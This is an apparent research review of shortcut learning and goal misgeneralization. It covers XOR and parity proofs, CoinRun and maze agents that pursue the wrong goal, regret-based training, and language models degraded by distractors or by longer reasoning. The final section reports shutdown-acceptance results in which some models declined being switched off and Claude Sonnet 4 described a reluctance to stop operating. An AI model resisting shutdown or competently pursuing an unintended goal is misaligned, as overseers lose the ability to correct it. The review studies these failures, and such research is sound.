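### A proof that the shortcut comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a small network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can favor a shortcut over the true rule. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The true rule is XOR, or "exclusive or": the label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

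Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number works alone. The proof follows the weights of a two-layer network through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, every hidden unit's weight on the third number takes the sign that makes the unit vote with the shortcut.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but the initial push they receive is smaller by a factor of about √d.
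3. Once the network gets most examples right, the shortcut weights grow more slowly. By then they are large enough to suppress the growth of the XOR weights.

As d increases, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been enough, up to minor factors, to learn XOR.

The theorem assumes fresh examples at every step, large batches and small starting weights. It also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so exceptions become vanishingly rare as d grows. This last condition is essential, since the network did learn XOR in simulations with 100 numbers per input and a large enough fixed share of exceptions, though some of its units kept the shortcut.

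Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had seen a similar pattern in the experiments in *Complexity Matters*. Simpler or more reliable shortcuts slowed down the learning of the true rule. But with unlimited fresh data, a network eventually learned the true rule perfectly even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time.

### The parity experiment

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that a weaker shortcut made the true rule harder to learn in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. This is the opposite of what the discussion above suggests.

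Each example is a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network has to classify their sum as odd or even (its parity). The shortcut is to answer with the parity of the largest number. This gives the right answer for 3, 8, 15, 6 and 3, because the sum (35) and the largest number (15) are both odd. It gives the wrong answer for 3, 8, 14, 6 and 2, because the sum (33) is odd but the largest number (14) is even.

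The researchers varied how often the shortcut was right in the 16,384 training examples. They tested the networks on 2,048 sequences for which the shortcut was always wrong. A run counted as a success if the network got all 2,048 right in at least one check during 15,000 passes through the training data. The table gives the number of successes out of 30 runs. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which positions in the sequence it takes information from.

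| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the one-layer, one-head networks put almost all their attention on the largest number and got nearly every exception wrong. The two-layer networks started out the same way. In the successful runs, accuracy on the exceptions then rose, sometimes after a few hundred passes and sometimes after more than 10,000, while accuracy on the other examples stayed close to perfect.

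At 50%, the networks failed because they did not find the general rule, not because they relied on the shortcut. A shortcut that is right half the time carries no information about the answer, and the two-layer, two-head networks put only about 8% of their attention on the largest number. Networks can still find the general rule with balanced data. When Chou and Hoang used only numbers from 0 to 10, the same kind of network succeeded in all ten runs at 50%.

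With stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached a perfect score at 90%, but 15 of those later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut.

### Do the exceptions take over?

Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut helps because, once a network solves most examples with it, those examples produce almost no gradient. The exceptions still produce large gradients, which push the network towards a rule that covers them too. A two-layer network has room to learn that rule alongside the shortcut, while in a one-layer network the two compete for the same weights.

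The arithmetic supports only part of this account. For a yes-or-no answer, the push from one example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Suppose a network relies entirely on a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and is 90% confident in it. Each exception then pushes nine times as hard as an ordinary example (0.9 against 0.1). But ordinary examples are nine times as common, so their total push towards the shortcut (0.9 × 0.1) equals the exceptions' total push against it (0.1 × 0.9). The shortcut stops growing, but the exceptions don't dominate. LaBonte and Muthukumar's equations have the same balance point.

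Chou and Hoang's one-layer, one-head networks ended up almost exactly at the balance point. At the end of training, the gradient from exceptions was 8.8 times as large as that from ordinary examples when the shortcut was right 90% of the time, and 2.4 times as large when it was right 70% of the time. At the balance point, these ratios would be 9 and 2.3. The two-layer, two-head networks went well past the balance point at 90%, with an average ratio of 16.8. But the ratio varied widely between runs, and because it was measured at the end of training, it could be a result of learning the true rule as well as a cause.

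Both groups of examples push the network towards the true rule, since that rule is right for all of them. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of a single unit, these pushes add up to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 at the balance point, so the true rule can keep growing after the shortcut has stopped growing. This helps explain how a network escapes from a shortcut. It doesn't explain why balanced data were worse, because the push towards the true rule is stronger at 50% (0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5).

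Another explanation is that the shortcut was a step towards the true rule. The largest number is one of the five that the network has to add, so a network that learns to tell whether that number is odd or even has learned something it needs for the sum. Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this. They measured how well the attention heads distinguished odd from even numbers, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. By the time their focus on large numbers peaked, the two-layer, two-head networks had reached 0.80 at 90% but only 0.29 at 50%. In the XOR problem and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the shortcut used separate inputs and did not help with the true rule. Repeating the parity experiment with a shortcut unrelated to the sum, such as an extra marker in the sequence, would help decide between the explanations.

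Chou and Hoang's other tasks don't settle the matter, because each of their shortcuts also used one of the numbers in the sum. When the shortcut was the first number's parity, the two-layer, two-head networks again went from no successes with a shortcut that was right 50% of the time to 23 with one that was right 90% of the time. In another task, the networks had to give the sum's remainder after division by three, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder, which is right a third of the time by chance. The same networks succeeded in none of 30 runs when the shortcut was right a third of the time, but in 27 when it was right 50% of the time and 28 when it was right 15% of the time. At 15%, the shortcut still carried information because it was wrong more often than it would be by chance.

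The advantage of a second layer was less consistent. When the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, networks with one layer and one head were the most successful, with 15 successes out of 30 at 50%. No two-layer network had more than 8 successes.

Chou and Hoang say their evidence about the mechanism is correlational. They present their results as a challenge to the common advice to balance training data by removing examples that a shortcut solves, but they didn't test any balancing methods. The results show that balancing can remove information that helps a network learn. Because the networks are tiny and the tasks artificial, the results give little guidance on how often this happens with ordinary data.

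### Where shortcuts sit in vision networks

If a shortcut were confined to one part of a network, engineers could retrain or replace that part. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a part in four kinds of image network. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained hybrids, with some blocks learning from images that contained a shortcut and the others from the same images without it.

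In one test, the shortcut was a small handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph, which matched the object's category in nearly all the training images. A ResNet-18 network trained on these images misclassified 25.3% of test images with random digits, compared with 4.3% for a copy trained on images with random digits from the start. Training only the last block on images with random digits closed about three quarters of this gap, so the earlier blocks must have kept most of the information needed to recognise the objects. Training the first five blocks on images with random digits and only the last on images with matching ones closed the whole gap.

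Several blocks contributed to the shortcut in each of the four networks. The earlier and middle blocks made the digit easy to use, and the last blocks stopped using much of the object information that the network could still detect. The last block accounted for between 67% and 88% of this drop in use across the networks and three image collections.

The layers where networks picked up the spurious feature varied more. They picked up the corner digit in relatively early layers, but in photographs of faces, where gender was a shortcut for predicting hair colour, they picked up gender mostly in the second-to-last block. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods that adjust particular layers need to suit both the network and the data.

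## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal

The networks in the last section only classified their inputs. When a network chooses actions instead, an easy wrong rule can look like a purpose, because the agent may follow it skilfully through situations it has never met. The best-known example is the agent from the first section that runs past its coin. It plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, gets past pits and monsters, and collects a coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for their 2021 paper *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

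### The coin on the right

The agent received the screen pixels as input, and its only reward came from reaching the coin. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels generated by a program, so it had to learn to handle obstacles in general. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end. The researchers then tested the agent on new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dealt with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level unless it ran into the coin by chance.

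The designers had rewarded the right thing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the experiment to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers give a system a goal that poorly represents what they want. In its example of misspecification, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but their answers were no more accurate.

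"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could not tell from its rewards that the coin mattered. Koch and colleagues argue that this is what makes the problem hard, since realistic tasks are likely to contain many such stand-ins for the intended goal. They suspect that training favoured "go right" because it is so simple to carry out, which fits the preference for easy features described in the last section.

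Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them and missed it in the other 40.87%. That sounds like partial success, but a blind rule that randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50%. Many coins simply lie on the way. The researchers think the agent's extra 3.63 points came from avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their percentages aren't comparable with those of Koch and colleagues, who scored the agents against a different baseline.)

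To see how much variety it takes to prevent the failure, Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training levels. In the test, they counted goal failures, where the agent misses the coin but reaches the end of the level, and capability failures, where it dies or gets stuck. Goal failures became rarer as the share of moved coins rose. Commenting on the team's blog post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), adamShimi pointed out that moving 2% of the coins had cut goal failures to about a third, but that capability failures had become more frequent, so total failures fell by less. adamShimi guessed that these agents had learned that going right was not enough, but had not become competent at anything better.

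### Right, or to the wall?

Even "get to the end of the level" was a slightly wrong description of what the agent had learned. Its network had two outputs, an actor that chose the next move and a critic that estimated future reward to help train the actor. Koch and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference.

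They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. But in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right, whereas an actor aiming for that spot would have stopped there. The actor had learned "move right", and the critic had learned "the wall is good". Both rules fit every training level, and neither involves the coin. Inferring an agent's goal from one kind of test is therefore risky, since a second test can distinguish goals that produced the same behavior in the first.

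The team found similar failures in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere.

Another maze contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with five keys and ten chests, every key leads to a reward, so it makes sense to collect them all. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, five of the keys are worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show how many keys the player holds. The agent had learned to overvalue the keys, which, unlike the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, were needed to get the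 reward.

### How a wrong goal differs from a loss of skill

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that shows both kinds of failure. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it learns to follow a partner that knows the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead left the view alone and replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent moved through the obstacles as well as before but kept following its partner, even though it could observe the penalties it was getting.

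Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a total of 0 or 1. The agent got a large negative score because it was still skilled enough to follow the bad partner. Researchers treat goal failures as a separate danger mainly because a competent system with the wrong goal can steer towards outcomes far worse than the accidents an incompetent system can cause.

Drawing the line in practice takes a definition of having a goal. Koch and colleagues say that an agent has one if describing it that way helps to predict what it does, whether or not anything inside the network represents the goal. The later version of their paper turns this into a calculation that compares two explanations of a path through a grid:

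1. The mover was heading for some square, with occasional random steps.
2. The mover followed a fixed rule that responds only to the kind of cell in front of it.

The calculation compares the probability of the observed path under each explanation, averaged over all the possible target squares or rules. It classified paths to both the right square and the wrong square as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. For a mover that wandered at random from unfamiliar starting points, the probability was 0.07. But the researchers had constructed these paths to represent each kind of failure, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

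The definition also requires the agent to earn a low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't formally specify how low. The definition of capability in *Goal Misgeneralization* is also imprecise, and explicitly provisional. It counts a system as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it perform the task well.

### A thousand agents and a yellow line

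In another experiment by Koch's team, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem instead, it generally went to the gem, so it seemed to rely more on colour than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes.

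The researchers first had to remove some flaws in the original set-up. Shrinking the image to the size the agent receives made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also different shades of yellow. In the simplified mazes, a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one took 96, so it was easy to tell whether an agent had kept its skill. The researchers also found that agents step on an object by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of tests as a full preference.

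The researchers then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference between the two. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

The explanation is that a computer stores an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. In the green grid, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training. In the red grid, a green line on a black background doesn't show up, but the yellow gem does. An agent that had learned to use the green grid could go for the green line, while one that had learned to use the red grid would go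 for the gem. Both grids worked equally well in training, so which one an agent used was arbitrary.

On black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. If the explanation were complete, an agent's choice between these lines would largely determine its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, but the relation was only moderately strong (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

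The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Someone who trained and tested only 100 agents would probably have missed this behaviour.

### Goals left over from earlier training

The seed is only one influence on which goal an agent acquires. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how earlier training affects that goal. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve learned a single goal, and the other 96 learned one goal followed by another. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 pairings, many of which included colours or shapes it had never seen.

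The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so that a lead of 1 point means choosing A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. This is the reverse of the apparent preference in Koch's mazes, but the objects and mazes were different. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so they could not measure how much the seed mattered.

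They found that values from the first stage of training survived the second, and that a feature shared by both goals prevented the agent from learning much about the new goal. They model an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. In this model, training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level, and features that the network picks up more easily get more of the increase. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, in which the network is twice as sensitive to shape as to colour and the fixed level is 1.

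| Feature | After training on a red cross | After a red cross, then a black cross | After a black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

When the second stage begins, the black cross is already worth 0.80 because it is a cross. Only 0.20 remains to be learned, and most of that again goes to the shape, so black ends up with a fifth of the value it would otherwise have had. The second stage does not reduce the value of red. At the end, the red cross is worth 1.16 and the black cross 1.00, so the agent would prefer its old goal to the one it just trained on.

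The full model has 57 parameters and covers 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounted for only a small part of the differences between agents.

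### Why a good average permits the wrong goal

The first section introduced distinguishing levels, such as a maze where going to the corner is a poor way to get the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can ignore the cheese and still count as well trained if these levels are rare enough in training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average reward over the training levels. In practice it stops somewhat short of the best possible average, and the shortfall that training tolerates is called the optimization tolerance. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.02. An ideal agent earns 1 in every maze, while an agent that always goes to the corner earns 1 if the cheese is there and 0 otherwise.

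| Share of training mazes with the cheese moved | Average reward of the corner-seeking agent | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.99 | Yes |
| 2% | 0.98 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.90 | No |

The corner-seeking agent can lose at most the whole reward in each distinguishing maze, so its average shortfall can't exceed the share of such mazes. If that share is at or below the tolerance, training may end with this agent. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes in deployment, its average reward falls to 0.10.

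The theorem shows that training can produce such an agent, but not how often it will. That depends on which rules are easy for the network to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related result for training that does not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one. The resulting agent may pursue the other goal in new situations.

### Training against the worst case

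Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replacing the average with the worst case. An agent's regret in a level is

regret = best possible reward in that level − the agent's reward

Minimax regret training uses a second program, the adversary, to search for the levels where the agent's regret is highest. The agent then trains on those levels to reduce its regret. Against the corner-seeking agent, the adversary would choose mazes where the cheese is somewhere else and the regret is 1. This holds whether such mazes make up 10% of the original collection or one in a million, because the adversary doesn't weight them by how common they are.

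An ideal agent has no regret in any maze. If training gets within 0.02 of that ideal, the agent's regret is at most 0.02 on any mix of mazes, including the one in deployment. This guarantee rules out the corner-seeking agent, but it covers only mazes that the adversary could have chosen, and it is weaker when the agent can't see the whole maze.

Maximizing the worst-case reward would not work as well as using regret. If the cheese is walled off, every agent earns 0. An adversary looking for low rewards could keep choosing that maze, although the agent has nothing to learn from it. The regret there is also 0, so an adversary looking for high regret would have no reason to choose it.

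The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first and usually on a dish in the second, while the third had keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. There is no single safe percentage. Ordinary training on random levels led to the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds until the share reached about 10%, but about 1% was enough in the dish world. In CoinRun, Abdel Sadek and colleagues say 2% prevents the failure, which is much lower than the one-third figure from the blog comment.

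Two methods approximated minimax regret. One stores levels where the agent's regret has been high and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels to create new ones. In the corner world, every version of both methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some learned it with fewer.

The adversary can repeat a distinguishing level only after coming across one. When the share of these levels was very small, most versions still produced agents with the wrong goal. At 0%, the adversary could succeed only if its changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

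The other source was the estimate of regret. The adversary needs the best possible reward to calculate regret, but in most applications nobody knows it, so the practical versions used the highest reward that any attempt had earned in that level so far. If a maze has three chests and the agent usually opens one and has never opened more, the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is two chests. In the key world, where agents rarely happened to do well on the distinguishing levels, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the true best reward, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three worlds at every share above zero.

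All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Designers can easily ensure this in a maze, but they are most likely to overlook something in rare situations. If agents were mistakenly rewarded for reaching the corner in a maze with moved cheese, the adversary would find high regret in every agent that went for the cheese, and training would strengthen the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and leave the problem to future work.

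### Agents that ask for help

If developers can't produce situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one before deployment, an agent might still recognise them when they arise and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, stood in for the human expert. Whenever the first agent was uncertain enough about its next move, the expert chose it instead.

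Help improved the agent's scores, even when the agent asked very rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and hardly ever at the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when uncertain, probably because more requests came early in the level. Asking when a program detected unusual images, or unusual activity inside the agent's network, worked about as well as asking at random.

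To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the screen image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the first agent's internal summary of the image. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% of the time without one, mostly near ledges, where coins often happened to be. Both programs did far better than any of the other methods, but the second apparently did so without detecting where the coin was.

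Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, and jbkjr and Langosco had found that some internal features of a CoinRun agent seemed to respond to coins, though inconsistently. If Trinh's team is right, training had discarded the information the agent needed to detect that something had changed. Take-the-best also ignores most of its cues, but it can still use them in the next decision.

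Armstrong and colleagues' system, ACE, first explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. It then produced two guesses about what the original reward had been for, one matching the coin and the other the right-hand end. A person can pick the right guess by looking at one picture for each. After more training based on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued both goals at once got it in 65.42%. ACE is proprietary, and its score doesn't show how many of the remaining failures came from a lack of skill.

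### Language models in the same kind of test

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move through a grid described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. It made few moves off the shortest route, and 75% of those were towards the key.

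This behavior resembles that of the agent that collected too many keys, but it is much milder, since the model nearly always did what it was supposed to do. It is also harder to explain, because nobody has traced GPT-OSS-20B's bias toward keys to anything in its training, whereas Koch and colleagues knew that their agent had trained in mazes with too few keys.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a much more drastic failure. They first trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters responding to multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. After this stage, the model began about half its replies as Alice and the other half as Bob.

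The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. Only answers given as Alice could earn a reward in this training, so the model came to always answer as Alice, who refuses questions labelled B. Training on questions labelled B had the reverse effect.

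The model still had the knowledge it needed, because the questions were identical. In one variation, the characters gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, so the model had to work out the right answer first. Rewarding answers under one label again damaged performance under the other. The same pattern appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers don't expect natural failures to look much like this. The experiment shows that rewarding a model on one set of tasks can make it worse at another set that needs the same skill, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. One extension is relevant to a common remedy, which is to keep training a system on new situations as they come up. The researchers built a model whose behavior depended on the year attached to each task. Training it on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks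 but left it poor at tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those, but it still failed on 2027 tasks.

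## Language models that reason about irrelevant details

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. More steps usually help with hard problems, so developers often let users choose how much a model reasons. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which more reasoning makes the answers worse. They call this inverse scaling, which means that performance falls as a resource such as reasoning increases.

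### Counting an apple and an orange

In one of their questions, you have an apple and an orange, and the model must work out how many fruits you have. Between the setup and the final question, the researchers put one to five irrelevant statements, such as the probability that the fruits have certain weights. In a second version, they inserted pieces of Python code, but the answer is still two.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one, they told the model to use all of a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared the answer that had the shortest reasoning with the one that had the longest.

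With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with the mathematical distractors and about 80% with the code distractors. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, but only when it set the length of its own reasoning. In the written reasoning, models typically started with the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to them. They often tried to use every piece of information in the prompt.

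R1's result doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes errors, because R1 set its own length and may have taken longer when it had already made a mistake. Comparing five answers to the same question doesn't rule this out. Opus 4 also got worse when the researchers set the length, which suggests that the extra reasoning itself did harm. The instruction to use every token doesn't seem to be the reason, since Opus 4 still got worse when the prompt said it could stop early. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which a model reaches the right answer, then revises it and follows a longer, wrong line of reasoning.

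Irrelevant remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered the models' accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Accuracy also held up on GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems with irrelevant facts added. Those facts are simple, while the mathematical distractors in the counting task look harder than the question itself.

OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect on the counting task with mathematical distractors, but it had trouble with a simple question worded like the birthday paradox. The question describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Adding distractors to this question raised o3's accuracy. Gema and colleagues suggest that o3 associated the familiar wording with a difficult solution, and that the distractors made the wording harder to recognise. If so, the wording was a spurious cue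 to the type of problem.

### Predicting grades from sleep and stress

In another task, the model had to predict a real student's grade, from 0 to 10, based on study hours, sleep, stress level and other habits. Study hours were the best cue, and their correlation with the actual grades was 0.73.

Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours to predict grades. As it reasoned more, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. The model can easily argue that a tired or stressed student will get poor grades, but it can't work out from that argument how much sleep and stress matter in these data.

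The researchers then added 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt. Every model became more accurate, and longer reasoning no longer reduced accuracy for any model except o3-mini. The models used the grades of the most similar students as a guide, much like the nearest-neighbour method in the German-city contest.

The table shows how three of the nine models changed as their reasoning grew longer. "No clear change" covers both flat and noisy results.

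| Task | Who set the length | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Researchers | Worse | No clear change | No clear change |
| | Model | Worse | No clear change | Worse |
| Counting, code distractors | Researchers | Worse | Better | No clear change |
| | Model | Worse | No clear change | No clear change |
| Grades, no examples | Researchers | Worse | No clear change | Worse |
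| | Model | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Grades, with examples | Either | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Logic puzzles | Researchers | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| | Model | Worse | Worse | Worse |

On the logic puzzles, when Opus 4 chose how long to reason, its longest answers were its least accurate, but it did better when the researchers made it reason for longer. Its long answers were therefore probably more a result of difficulty with the puzzles than a cause of its errors.

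### Eleven data sets with noise added

Gema and colleagues wrote most of their tasks to provoke a particular failure. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) instead adds noise to 11 existing data sets, which cover questions about documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, presents 2,766 questions in four conditions: alone, after random documents, after an unrelated chat, and after a misleading text that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it.

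| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The last model's loss of 81%, the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 80%", depends heavily on one customer-service task, where the score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The model's ordinary average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average still fell substantially, from 80.2 to 57.0, and its losses varied widely by task. With misleading text, its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

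The models reasoned at greater length and answered less accurately as the irrelevant text added to a question became more similar to it. Adding longer irrelevant text did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning seems to come from treating text that resembles the question as relevant.

Lee and colleagues also turned the models into agents with tools such as document search and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models when given only the question, but worse in all three noisy conditions. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on the text their tools return, and that errors carry over from one step to the next. They didn't test this explanation separately. Such carried-over errors would resemble the cloned driver's problem, in which the system's own mistakes changed what it observed next.

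### Distraction or a wrong goal?

A lower score can't show whether a model was distracted or was competently pursuing a wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept heading right. The counting errors show no consistent goal, and the models count correctly when the distractors are removed or have little effect on the reasoning. The birthday question is closer to a wrong goal, since a model may competently solve a different problem from the one it was asked. But that mistake depends on the wording of one prompt and doesn't show that the model pursues the same goal elsewhere.

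The drops on NoisyBench's alignment tests are harder to interpret. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that the text doesn't answer, such as whether a lawyer or a bartender did well at school. The right answer is that nobody can tell. With the misleading texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5, and DeepSeek R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. Lee and colleagues cite these drops as evidence that even random content triggers misalignment, but with random documents or chats, the two models scored between 84.0 and 90.0.

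Two of the paper's examples show that such scores can reflect different kinds of failure. In one, a model saw the lawyer question after a random document, reasoned from the stereotype that bartenders do less well academically, and chose the lawyer, which is the bias BBQ is meant to detect. In the other, the question was which of two parents strictly obeys their husband, and the misleading text described one of them accepting her husband's view. The model cited this story as evidence for an answer that was wrong according to the answer key, but the story had given it a reason that the original question lacked.

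The errors with misleading text don't look like random guesses either. Under the paper's scoring rule, a model passes a BBQ question if any of its eight attempts is right. A model guessing at random among three options would pass 96% of the time, so a score of 60.5 means the text pushed Gemini towards the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

Another test, Survival Instinct, measures how often a model accepts being switched off. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 60% of answers without reasoning and 47% with the most reasoning. With more reasoning, o3's acceptance rose from 72% to 76%, and R1's hardly changed. Most results on their 15 safety tests were flat or noisy. In its longer answers, Sonnet 4 described a reluctance to stop operating but often questioned whether the reluctance was real. The test is multiple choice, so it doesn't show whether the model would act to avoid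 a shutdown.

In NoisyBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on Survival Instinct fell from 84.4 to 53.7 after an unrelated chat, but only to 82.5 after a misleading text. A settled aim to survive should not depend so strongly on an unrelated conversation. Noise did not always make models less safe. When Lee and colleagues tested disguised harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 38.1% without noise to 49.0% after random documents, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 82.3% to 75.9%. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase.

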